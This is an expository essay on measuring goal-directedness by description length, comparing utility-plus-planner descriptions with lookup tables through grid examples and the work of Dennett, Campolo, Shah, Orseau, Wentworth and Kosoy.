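# Goal-directedness as compression: when a utility function and a planner describe behavior briefly

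## Why any behavior fits some utility function, and how description length is counted

Goal-directedness is the property of acting in pursuit of some end. A commuter walking to the station is goal-directed, but most people would say a stone rolling down a hill is not. Philosophers of mind use the notion to ask when a thing has desires. In AI safety, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls it a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, meaning a function that scores outcomes or whole histories of events. The definition that decision theory seems to offer, on which a system has a goal if its behavior maximizes some utility function, therefore counts every system as having a goal. On the compression account, a system is goal-directed when a short utility function, given to a general-purpose planner,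 describes its behavior in many fewer bits than a direct description would need.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in one cell of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered from the left. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays in place if a wall blocks the move. Cell 11 contains a charger.

The environment is the rule that turns a situation and an action into the next situation, here the layout of cells and walls. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. "Always move right" is one of 2^11 = 2,048 deterministic policies, since each of the eleven cells allows two actions. A reward function scores each step, for example 1 if the step ends in cell 11 and 0 otherwise. The utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting a little less so that the sum stays finite. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018)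 defines these terms for the general case, where everything may depend on the whole past. There, an environment gives probabilities for the next observation, a policy gives probabilities for the next action, and a utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history at each step.

A planner takes a reward function and a model of the environment and returns a policy. The simplest planner works out, for each cell and each action, the largest total reward the robot can still collect, and picks the action with the larger total. Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier. From cell 10, moving right earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Moving left delays the charger by two steps, so it earns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Moving right has the larger total in every other cell too, so the planner returns "always move right". If the reward were for reaching cell 1 instead, the same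 procedure would return "always move left".

### The reward that fits everything

We can also construct a reward function from a policy. For example, eleven coin flips might pick a policy that goes right in cell 1, left in cells 2 and 3, right in cell 4, and so on with no pattern. The behavior-copying reward is 1 whenever the robot takes the action this policy prescribes for its current cell, and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, so the planner returns it. This construction works for any policy, so saying that the robot maximizes a utility function doesn't rule out any behavior.

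*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the general case in one line, using a reward of 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every action it never takes. Using 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 matters when a run can end early. If the policy leads the robot to switch itself off, then with rewards of 1 and 0 the robot might do better by deviating from the policy once, staying on and collecting more points. With 0 and −1, no history can total more than the 0 that the policy earns. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. If it chooses among actions at random, any other policy that keeps to the same actions is also optimal, so the reward doesn't determine the probability of each action.

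*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) used a version of this construction earlier to show that a suitable reward function could in principle rule out every kind of misbehavior the paper listed. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and suppose the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Every optimal policy then stays inside H. The paper adds that in practice a learned reward model also needs the capacity to represent such a function and a reasonable amount of data to learn it from. This qualification matters here because, although a fitting reward function always exists, some take longer to describe than others.

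*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates an argument by AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that maximizing some utility function does not make a behavior goal-directed, because every behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behaviors are goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a real connection between maximizing utility and being goal-directed. The classical theorems do not overcome Shah's argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it maximized expected utility, but they put no limit on what the agent may prefer. If the outcomes are whole histories, no observed sequence of actions can break the conditions.

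One possible repair is to let the reward depend only on where the robot ends up and never on what it does. This has some bite. In a corridor of three cells, no such reward singles out the policy "right in cell 1, left in cell 2, right in cell 3":

- Staying in cell 3 means that standing there is worth more than stepping to cell 2, which is what a robot in cell 1 does. So cell 3 is worth more than cell 1.
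- Moving left from cell 2 means that cell 2 is worth more than cell 3, and hence more than cell 1.
- Moving right from cell 1 means that entering cell 2 pays more than entering cell 1. A robot that shuttles between the two then does better to start from cell 1, which makes cell 1 worth more than cell 2.

Defining rewards only on states still leaves two problems. A reward that is the same in every state makes all eight policies optimal, and if the state includes a record of past actions, a reward on states can again fit any behavior. Counting description length solves both problems, provided the count includes everything a reader would need to recover the policy.

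### Codes, bits and two-part descriptions

A code assigns each possible message a codeword, a string of zeros and ones whose length is the message's description length in bits. If messages follow one another, no codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one stops. For example, a robot might use four actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition and average 1.75 bits per action, compared with 2 bits if all four codewords had the same length.

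An optimal code uses −log2 p bits for an event of probability p. The strings that begin with a codeword of length l make up a share 2^−l of all possible strings, and the codewords' shares cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality). A shorter codeword for one action therefore requires longer ones for others. The average length is lowest when each action's share equals its probability, so 2^−l = p and l = −log2 p. When −log2 p is not a whole number, coding many events together can bring the average length per event as close as desired to the average of −log2 p. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* treats learning as data compression and develops the link between code lengths and probabilities in detail.

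An observer who doesn't know the probabilities in advance has to state them too, so the description has two parts. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a paper on Kolmogorov and algorithmic statistics, gives the standard notation: L(H) bits for the hypothesis, plus L(D|H) bits for the data once the reader knows the hypothesis. Suppose an observer records a hundred moves of the corridor robot, ninety to the right and ten to the left. A plain list takes 100 bits. Under the hypothesis "right with probability 0.9", each move right takes 0.15 bits and each move left takes 3.32, for a total of about 47. Even if stating the hypothesis takes another ten bits, the two-part description is only about 57 bits long.

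If the hypothesis leaves a set of equally likely possibilities, the length of the second part is the logarithm of the size of the set. If the eleven-cell corridor has chargers at both ends and the robot is rewarded for reaching either, the planner finds two best policies, which differ only in cell 6, where both chargers are equally far away. One more bit specifies which policy the robot follows. The specification cost is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual policy among all those the utility function and planner allow. A reward that is the same everywhere takes almost no bits to state, but it allows all 2,048 policies, so its specification cost is eleven bits, as many as a lookup table that lists the action for each cell.

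The behavior-copying reward goes to the other extreme, putting the whole description in the first part and leaving nothing to specify in the second. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* points out that a hypothesis that permits only the data itself can always reach the smallest possible total, so minimizing the sum is not enough, and the aim is a nearly minimal total whose first part is simple. An observer therefore can't conclude anything about a policy's goals from a short total without comparing it with the length of a direct description of the same policy.

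### Kolmogorov complexity

The number of bits needed to describe a utility function such as "1 for a step that ends in cell 11" depends on the code for hypotheses. The most general option is to use computer programs as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed reference machine. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

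The reference machine has to be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer given a description of it. *Meaningful Information* sets this up by listing all Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as T1, T2 and so on, and fixing a universal machine that takes an index i and a program p and produces whatever machine T_i would produce from p. Complexity is then

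K(x) = min { 2l(i) + 1 + l(p) : T_i(p) = x },

where l counts bits and the minimum runs over all indices and programs. The index costs 2l(i) + 1 bits, rather than l(i), because the machine needs to know where i stops and p begins. A run of l(i) ones followed by a zero can announce the length.

So K is already a two-part description, made by choosing a machine and then writing a program for it. In *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025), the machine carries the regularities in x and the program carries what is left. A probability model gives an upper bound on the length of the irregular part, the sum of −log P over the data. The paper reports no known earlier work on bounding the length of the regularities, and it derives such a bound for finite, discrete cases. In a description by goals, the utility function belongs to the regularities, whose length is harder to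 bound.

No algorithm computes the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string, so anyone applying the idea has to use a particular code or an upper bound instead. Because K ignores running time, some formal measures of goal-directedness also penalize computation.

The choice of reference machine can shift K only so far. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, depending on U and V alone, such that

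|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof is that U can run any V-program with an interpreter for V placed in front of it. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, and the same argument works with U and V swapped.

### From the intentional stance to compression

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected goals with efficient description well before anyone applied these tools to policies. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the system's makeup. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he counts some computers as intentional systems because we can predict them "most efficiently" by taking this stance, and he leaves aside whether they really have beliefs. The word "most" matters because everything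 would qualify if the stance only had to yield predictions, just as everything maximizes some utility function.

Orseau and colleagues compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions using three examples. A falling stone can be treated as wanting to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

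In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the standard of efficiency precise. He printed six frames of 900 dots each. The same program generated all six by alternating black squares with white ones and adding varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a frame with little noise can be sent in fewer by giving the rule for the squares and a list of exceptions. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves nothing. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

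The length of the description depends on how the exceptions are coded. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so naming nine exceptions takes some 90 bits, which leaves the description much shorter than the plain list. At 25 percent noise, the level Dennett gives for two of his frames, there are about 225 exceptions, and naming them one at a time would take over 2,000 bits, far more than the plain list. With the probability code, each exception takes 2 bits and each normal dot 0.415, for a total of about 730. The pattern therefore passes the test by a modest margin, since any description shorter than the plain list is enough.

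A footnote in the paper addresses an obvious cheat, which is to give each frame a name and send just the letter F. This fails because the names would have to cover all 2^900 possible 900-dot frames, so they would need 900 bits. The behavior-copying reward is the same sort of cheat. A short fixed program can recover a deterministic policy from the reward by picking whichever action has reward 1, and another short program can write out the reward from the policy. The complexities of the reward and the policy therefore differ by at most a constant, so describing the behavior through a "goal" makes the description no shorter.

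Dennett also allowed that two different patterns in the same data can both be real. One observer bets on the next dot using a simple rule and accepts many errors, while another finds some order in those errors and uses a more complicated rule. Both do better than chance. Similarly, two different goals might each shorten the description of one policy, so passing the test does not guarantee that a system has a single true goal.

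Dennett's most striking case is a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. The computer would fill about ten trillion cells. An observer who treats it as a chess player can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, and Dennett calls the compression "stupendous". I think the example conflates shorter description with less calculation, since much of what the observer avoids is calculation, and description length counts only bits. The prediction is also less exact than the full calculation. Dennett concedes that in chess the stance usually eliminates only about ninety percent of the legal moves. With thirty legal moves, that reduces the bits needed to specify the actual move from 4.9 to 1.6, and those 1.6 bits still count toward the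 description length.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, combined the two lines of thought to address the problem of empty utility functions. She suggested requiring the utility function and the agent's prior beliefs to have low description complexity, which she took to mean that the intentional stance is useful only if it compresses. The beliefs are counted because a planner with a mistaken model of the world behaves differently, so a reader would need that model too. *Goals and short descriptions* reaches a similar view from reinforcement learning. Because any policy can be produced by some reward function, the relevant measure is the reward function's complexity relative to the size of the environment. The exact claim is that, with the planner, the model of the environment and the code fixed in advance, a policy is goal-directed to the extent that describing it through some utility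 function takes fewer bits than describing it directly, without the planner. The first description includes the bits needed to state the utility function and the bits needed to specify the policy given that function and the planner.

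## When a goal is shorter than a table of actions

A lookup table for a robot in a maze has one entry for each square, so a maze with four times as many squares needs a table four times as long. The instruction "get to the exit" is the same length in both mazes. Michele Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* bases an account of goal-directedness on this difference. It uses K(π|D), the length of the shortest program that outputs the policy π when given the maze layout D. Most lookup tables have no pattern that a program could exploit, so their K(π|D) grows in step with the number of squares.

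Campolo's goal-based description has a short procedure p, which reads the layout and returns a reward function, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. In the maze, p assigns a reward of 1 to the exit and the same small negative reward to every other square, so the planner finds the quickest way out. p only has to recognize the exit, so the same p works in any larger maze. If the rewards vary from square to square with no pattern, p has to list them and grows as fast as the table of actions.

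Campolo calls p a compressor because it extracts from D the small part that concerns the goal, and calls the planner a decompressor because it expands that part into a full policy. An error in a compressed file can spoil much of the decompressed file, and Campolo warns that a small mistake in a goal can similarly produce a policy very far from the intended one.

People who build such systems use the same saving. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that specifying a reward function for a task is often easier than writing out the steps as a policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But in its own example, driving, someone would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, and a reward function built from many such weights might not be short.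 Whether a goal is shorter than a table therefore depends on the case, and in a simple case we can count the lengths exactly.

### A target on a grid

A robot moves on an open grid with n rows and n columns. It can go up, down, left or right, a move into the outer wall leaves it in place, and it stops when it reaches a target cell. A table needs two bits to name one of four moves, and it needs an entry for every cell except the target:

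table = 2(n² − 1) bits.

The goal description starts with the target's row and column, at log2 n bits each. The planner takes c bits. The rest is specification cost. In the target's own row or column only one move is best, but in each of the other (n − 1)² cells two moves are equally good, for example up and right when the target lies above and to the right. If the robot's choices among them follow no pattern, each takes one bit:

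goal = 2 log2 n + c + (n − 1)² bits.

Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits. On a 5 by 5 grid, the table is far shorter, at 48 bits against about 1,021 for the goal description. On a 100 by 100 grid, the table takes 19,998 bits and the goal description about 10,814. The goal description first becomes shorter on a 31 by 31 grid. However large the grid, the table is never much more than twice as long as the goal description, because in most cells the target rules out only two of the four moves.

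A fixed tie-breaking rule removes most of the remaining description length. Suppose the planner ranks the four moves and, when several are equally good, takes the highest-ranked one. Specifying one of the 24 possible rankings takes 4.6 bits, which replace the 9,801 bits needed to break ties on the larger grid.

| Cells per side | Table | Goal, patternless ties | Goal, fixed tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
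| 5 | 48 | 1,021 | 1,009 |
| 31 | 1,920 | 1,910 | 1,014 |
| 100 | 19,998 | 10,814 | 1,018 |
| 1,000 | 1,999,998 | 999,021 | 1,025 |

The rule only helps if the robot breaks ties in a regular way. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, designed planners that do. Their robot starts in one corner of a square room and earns a reward for reaching the opposite corner. In a room 60 cells wide, every shortest route has 118 moves, 59 in each direction, so there are about 2^114 shortest routes. Their first algorithm finds the best moves in each cell by ordinary planning. It then searches among the ties, always extending the partial route with the lowest estimated Kolmogorov complexity. The routes it found mostly ran straight for long stretches or alternated between the two directions. The simplest route it found had an estimated complexity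 of 47.3 in a room 10 cells wide and 58.8 in the 60-cell room, where routes are more than six times as long. If the robot's choices had been recorded with one bit for each tie, the number of bits would have grown with the length of the route.

We can also use the grid to measure the effect of the errors Campolo warns about. Suppose the robot always moves to the target's column before moving to its row, and the target is in column 20. In seven-bit binary, 20 and 84 differ in one digit, so an error in that digit moves the target to column 84. This changes the robot's move in about 6,500 cells, while an error in one bit of the table changes its move in one cell.

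Counting 1,000 bits for the planner needs a justification, since the planner contains no information specific to this robot. If the observer already has a planner and doesn't count it, the goal description takes about 21 bits on the 5 by 5 grid even with patternless ties, less than half the length of the table. A compromise is to spread the 1,000 bits over many robots, each with its own target on its own small grid. The observer then states the planner only once and saves about 27 bits per robot, so the planner is worth stating from the 37th robot on. A general-purpose planner can therefore shorten the combined description of many systems even if it is too long to be worth stating for any one of them.

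### Exceptions and imperfect pursuit

Real systems deviate from any simple goal. Suppose the robot on the 100 by 100 grid follows the fixed rule except in 100 scattered cells. Naming the cells takes about 800 bits, since there are roughly 2^800 ways to choose 100 cells out of 9,999. Specifying which of the three other moves the robot makes in each cell takes up to 160 more bits, so each exception adds about ten bits in total. The whole description is therefore just under 2,000 bits, a tenth of the table. Campolo proposes agents of roughly this kind as a possible safety measure, with a compressed goal for most situations and explicitly specified behavior for a few unusual ones.

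Each exception takes fewer bits to specify as exceptions become more common, so requiring only that the goal description be shorter than the table is a surprisingly lenient test. By the same count, the goal description stays shorter until the robot breaks the rule in about 58 percent of the cells. Even then, the rule gives the right move in the other 42 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A robot that breaks the rule in half the cells would pass the test with a saving of only about 5 percent, so the size of the saving is a better guide to goal-directedness than whether there is one.

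Large savings are still strong evidence of some regularity. Short codewords are limited in number, so at most one policy in 2^k can have a description at least k bits shorter than the table. For a policy chosen by coin flips, the chance that any given code saves at least 20 bits is below one in a million.

An agent can also fall short of the optimum by design. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of its options, ranked by some evaluation function, instead of taking the best one. Campolo points out that replacing "best" with "a random pick from the top tenth" barely lengthens the description, and concludes that a quantilizer and an optimizer with the same evaluation function have more or less the same goal. This is right if the description only has to give the probability of each action, but reproducing the actual picks takes more bits. With 1,000 options, recording each pick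 from the top tenth takes 6.6 bits, compared with 10 without knowing the goal, so the goal shortens the record by only a third.

### Short descriptions without a goal

Rohin Shah accepted low complexity as one aspect of goal-directedness but objected that it is not sufficient. A policy that always takes action A has an extremely short description, but he would not call it goal-directed.

Shah had met the same difficulty in an earlier essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. An agent that searches through its actions for one whose name begins with the letter A resembles an optimizer, but most people wouldn't say it has a goal. Shah wanted to count "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and wrote that he knew of no theoretical way to draw the line. One reader suggested that the standard of goodness must not depend on how the agent represents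 its options. Renaming the actions would change what the letter-A agent does, even if its surroundings stayed the same.

Campolo agreed that the agent that always takes action A is not goal-directed, mainly because it does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. On this view, "action A" briefly describes the agent's behavior and could even be called its goal, but the agent lacks robustness. The same discussion raised locality as a second criterion, since the agent's goal concerns only its own output. Campolo thought locality was useful here but did not accept that a goal, understood as a short description, must always be a part of the world.

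The grid shows what robustness means. In an open grid, a robot that always moves up behaves just like one that is rewarded for standing in the top row and prefers "up" among equally good moves. If a short wall is in the way, the first robot pushes against it forever, while the second goes around. An observer who describes the first robot by the top-row goal must then list an exception for every cell from which the wall blocks its way. The more varied the situations a description must cover, the harder it is to mistake a simple habit for a goal.

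Shah's own example of this is tic-tac-toe. One player searches possible continuations of the game for the best move, while another looks up the same moves in a table. Under the normal rules they play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player adapts and the table keeps making the old moves. The two players therefore need different descriptions to cover both versions of the game, but the table's description can still include a goal. "Plays to win, and believes that three in a row still wins" is short and reproduces the table's moves in both versions. Judged by description length, the table has a goal and a false belief, whereas Shah's intuition was that it has no goal.

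Description length can deal with the agent that always takes action A, with no need to consider robustness. On the 100 by 100 grid, the planner and a reward for moving up describe the policy "always up" in slightly more than 1,000 bits. This is about a twentieth of the table, so a comparison with the table alone would count the robot as goal-directed. But a program that prints "up" for every cell might take 20 bits, which would make the goal an unnecessarily long description of the policy.

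The problem is clearer with a constant utility function. Without a tie-breaking rule, the description must still include the whole table, as in the corridor, plus the planner's 1,000 bits. With a rule that ranks "up" first, the constant function yields "always up" in about 1,005 bits, but the choice of "up" comes entirely from the rule.

This suggests testing any goal description by replacing its utility function with a constant, keeping the planner and its tie-breaking rule, and measuring how much longer the description becomes. For "always up", the length hardly changes. For a robot that heads for a target near the middle of the grid, the best constant substitute gives a rule such as "always left", which is wrong in about half the cells. Listing each exception increases the total from 1,018 bits to nearly 19,000.

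A utility function doesn't shorten the description of random behavior either. If the robot chooses every move by a fair four-way draw, its policy is fully described by "all moves are equally likely", and a utility function adds nothing to that. The moves it actually makes have no description shorter than a list of them. Orseau and colleagues tested this case in a small grid world with four colored balloons as the possible goals. They moved an object at random for 100 steps, which a plain list records in 200 bits. Converted to bits, their goal-based description took about 208 and their mechanical one about 204, both slightly longer than the list.

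They also made the object run in circles for 25 steps. A plain list of the moves took 50 bits. The mechanical description, which predicts each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front, took about 26 bits, while the goal-based one took about 54. Circling is highly compressible, but not with any of the four goals. Their full method turns this comparison into a probability that the system is an agent.

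The rule "move to the target's column, then to its row" also describes the robot that heads for a target, without using a planner. A program for this rule might take 100 bits, far fewer than the goal description's 1,018. In an open grid, then, even this robot fails the test for goal-directedness if the planner's length counts in full, and passes if it isn't counted. If the grid has walls, the rule needs an exception wherever a wall blocks the direct way, and a program that finds its way around arbitrary walls has to contain something very like a planner. The rival description can't be the shortest program of any kind, because a goal and a planner together are also a program and so could never be shorter than it. Either the rival must exclude a planner, or the measure must compare the policy's shortest program with the length of the goal alone.

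A compressible policy is goal-directed only if a utility function and a planner describe it more briefly than short descriptions that mention no goal do.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

The goal of reaching the ground leaves a falling stone's path almost entirely unspecified, so it saves little over listing the stone's positions. The principle of least action provides a much better candidate for a goal. Under constant gravity, a stone takes the path that minimizes its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the flight. An optimizer given this quantity, the two end points and the flight time returns the exact parabola, so no further bits are needed to specify the path. A stone would therefore count as goal-directed if the test required only a short utility function and a perfect fit. Newton's law rules the stone out because it gives the same path step by step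 from the starting position and velocity, without a search over paths or the landing point as an input.

The thermostat is harder to classify because the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a goal-based description of a thermostat set to 65 degrees, in which it wants the room that warm, notices at noon that the room is colder, and closes the switch because it believes this will help. Bennett approaches such cases through what he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to different sensory inputs, and he finds it incredible that physiology would reveal anything these behaviors share with each other but not with the animal's other behavior. The goal of getting food unifies them. A thermostat has one mechanism, which already accounts for everything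 it does, so a goal has nothing left to unify.

Bennett's condition has a direct counterpart in description length. A thermostat with one yes-or-no reading has a table of two rows, and no planner could describe it more briefly. A heating controller with ten such readings, about windows, sunlight, fuel and so on, has a table of 1,024 rows, but the goal "keep the room near 65 degrees" is the same length for both. If the controller's responses follow from that goal and a model of the house, the goal description is shorter than the table, as it is in a large maze. If a few independent switches produce the same responses, the mechanical description is also short, and the goal description loses its advantage.

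For a simple thermostat, the goal description and the table of actions differ in length by only a few bits, so which is shorter depends on how each is written. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) generalizes from this kind of dependence, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. This is a fair description of the thermostat but is less convincing for the large maze, where a gap of thousands of bits would remain even if rewording changed the length of either description by a hundred.

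Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network to show that people can be inclined to describe even an entirely reactive system in terms of a goal. The network plays Go at a high level without AlphaGo's usual search. The goal "win at Go" is shorter than the network's weights, but it doesn't determine the network's moves, so a fair comparison must also count the extra information needed to specify them.

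As a rough example, suppose that a typical Go position has 200 legal moves and that an observer who knows the network plays to win can narrow them to 20, the same ninety percent cut that Dennett allowed for chess. Each move then takes 4.3 bits to record instead of 7.6, which makes up for the 1,000 bits of a planner after about 300 moves, or three games. If the network's weights take 100 million bits, they become the shorter description after about 23 million moves, or 230,000 games, because an observer who has them needs no more bits to record later moves. Between those points, the goal and planner give a shorter description than either the weights or a plain list of moves. For the whole policy, the weights are far shorter, since Go has more than 10^170 legal positions and the goal doesn't fully determine the move in most of them. Whether the goal compresses the network's behavior therefore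 depends on how much of the behavior one wants to describe, and how exactly.

A reader of Campolo's post described a similar chess program, in which 50,000 bytes of code train a network of a billion bytes, and 100 bytes of that code recognize checkmate. The trained player's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 50,000 bytes, even if training takes a year, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. If the training procedure counts as the planner, the goal description needs no extra bytes to specify the player's behavior, because rerunning the code reproduces the network exactly. However, this planner is very specialized, and all but 100 of the 50,000 bytes describe how the network learns rather than what it learns to achieve.

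Any finding that the goal is the shorter description is provisional, because failing to find a short mechanical description of a network does not prove that none exists. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes how people once attributed the complexity of living things to an intelligent designer. The theory of natural selection later let them make more detailed predictions, including the timescales on which to expect evolutionary change. Shah uses the example to warn that people may treat "pursuing a goal" as a default model for whatever they don't yet understand.

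### Making the world cheap to describe

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), proved that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code. This well-known result has a similar name to the idea discussed here, but it concerns the length of a description of the world state the agent brings about. That length does not measure how many bits are needed to describe the agent's policy.

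Wentworth gives the example of building a house. If a code is designed for a world that probably contains a house, states with a house have short codewords and states with piles of lumber have long ones. Turning the lumber into a house then shortens the description of the world.

The proof constructs such a code from any utility function u. Let x be a state of the world and α any positive number, and give each state the probability

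P(x) = 2^(α u(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(α u(x)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An optimal code for these probabilities uses −log2 P(x) = log2 Z − α u(x) bits for state x. Since log2 Z is the same for every state, whatever raises the average utility lowers the average code length, and the two orderings of the agent's options are identical. For example, four states with utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0 get the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 when α = 1. Their codewords have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, always 3 minus the utility. An action that leads to the first state half the time and the third state otherwise has an average utility of 1 and an average length of 2 bits.

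If there are infinitely many states, Z may be infinite, so Wentworth keeps only the differences in length between states, which remain finite.

The average length is also the sum of two quantities. The first is the entropy of the world, which measures how unpredictable its state is under the agent's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits the code uses because the probabilities it assumes differ from the actual ones. When the agent cannot change the entropy, maximizing utility means making the actual probabilities resemble those the code assumes.

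A state with a short description therefore need not be simple in the ordinary sense. One reader asked about an agent that wants walls with as many holes as possible, since such walls take more bits to describe than smooth ones. Wentworth replied that smooth walls can be assigned even longer codewords. Another reader, localdeity, imagined a world with 2^100 states and an agent that dislikes 2^98 of them, chosen at random, and likes the rest equally. Narrowing the world down to the states the agent likes saves only 0.42 bits, which localdeity thought too little to justify the title. Wentworth regarded the small number as correct, because an agent that accepts three quarters of all possible states is easy to satisfy.

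The same example shows why the equivalence cannot tell goal-directed systems from others. Listing the 2^98 disliked states would take about 10^30 bits, far too many for the utility function to count as a brief description of behavior, but the equivalence still applies because it leaves out the length of the code itself. It also applies to the behavior-copying reward, if the states are whole histories. Every policy maximizes some utility function, so every policy also makes the world's description short in some code. On the 100 by 100 grid, a code that favors the target cell shortens the description of the robot's position from 13 bits to almost none once the robot arrives, whether it followed a plan or wandered there by chance.

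## Measuring how much harder a goal is to pursue than to state

Describing the robot on the 100 by 100 grid by its goal took almost 19,000 bits less than listing its moves. The saving is so large because a table is a weak rival. If the rival may be any program, the saving disappears, because "plan a route to this target on this map" is itself a program that outputs the policy. Suppose a computable planner returns the policy π when it receives a utility function U and an environment E. Then

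K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + c,

where c is the length of the planner and of the few instructions that join the parts together. The shortest program for π is never longer than the full goal description.

An observer could try to preserve the saving by not counting the planner. The shortest program for π can then be longer than U and E together, but by at most c, which is the same for every policy. The difference can't fall far below zero either. A short program turns any deterministic policy into its behavior-copying reward, so every such policy has a utility function at most slightly longer than itself. If the observer picks the best utility function each time, every such policy gets a score between two fixed limits, whether it moves a robot along a corridor or plays perfect chess.

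The reader of Campolo's post who described the chess program with 50,000 bytes of training code met the same difficulty. The reader had been thinking of the algorithm that runs while the agent acts, and a network that reacts at once runs a very different algorithm from a player that searches through possible games. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate the two, since a short program can specify "train a network on a googol of the searching player's moves".

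The difference in K doesn't track how well a player pursues its goal. Campolo thought that the simplest agent that wins at chess is probably a program that searches the complete tree of games, which plays perfectly. If that program took 1,000 bytes, it would be 900 bytes longer than its goal, the 100 bytes that recognize checkmate. The network in the same example plays worse, but reproducing its exact play may take close to the full 50,000 bytes, so its excess over the goal could be about fifty times as large.

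### Adding the cost of computation

Kosoy encountered the same inequality when she tried to make her suggestion about simple utility functions precise. She first responded by counting computation as well as length. Searching for a good move can take far more computation than checking whether a game is won, so a measure that includes computation can distinguish pursuing a goal from stating it.

Her complexity measure, C, applies to anything that reads symbols one at a time and responds to each, such as a policy reading observations. She represents it as an automaton with a finite set of internal states. A circuit of logic gates computes each response and the next state, and a program on a fixed universal machine writes out the circuit. In the chess example, the program is the training code, running it is the training, and the circuit is the trained network. C combines five quantities:

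- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time each response takes
- the space each response takes, which is either the circuit's depth or the number of bits needed to store the internal state, whichever is larger
- the time the program takes to produce the circuit
- the space the program needs while doing so

C is a weighted sum of these, using the logarithm of each of the two times. Kosoy calls the weights "prices", sets the weight of program length to 1, and leaves the others open, so some may be zero.

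The logarithms put search time and program length on the same scale. A brute-force search over all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps, and log2 2^n = n, which is also the number of bits needed to store the right string in the program.

They also make long computations add little to C. Suppose the chess program trains for a year on a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second. That is about 3 × 10^22 operations, the logarithm of which is about 75. With a coefficient of 1, the year of training adds as much to C as nine or ten bytes of code. C counts space without taking its logarithm, so the memory that holds a billion bytes of weights during training would add more to C than everything else combined unless its coefficient were tiny. Any figure for a trained network therefore depends heavily on the coefficients.

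Kosoy's definition compares the cost of a goal with the cost of achieving it equally well. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ0 || ζ) + C(U) + g.

The prior ζ (zeta) represents the agent's beliefs about its environment before it has observed anything, and "at least as well" means with at least as much expected utility according to those beliefs. C(U) is the complexity of a program that outputs a discount rate for later rewards, a circuit that tracks the relevant part of the history, and a circuit that scores that part. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ζ and a universal prior ζ0. It acts as a penalty on the agent's beliefs and is zero when ζ equals ζ0. The universal prior includes every finite environment and gives more weight to those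 with low C.

The condition covers every policy that does as well as π, so g depends on the simplest of them. Suppose a robot reaches its charger by a winding route that spells out a phone book. Its policy is very complex, but a direct route serves the goal at least as well and takes little code, so the complexity of the phone book doesn't increase g. If no finite automaton can match π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed.

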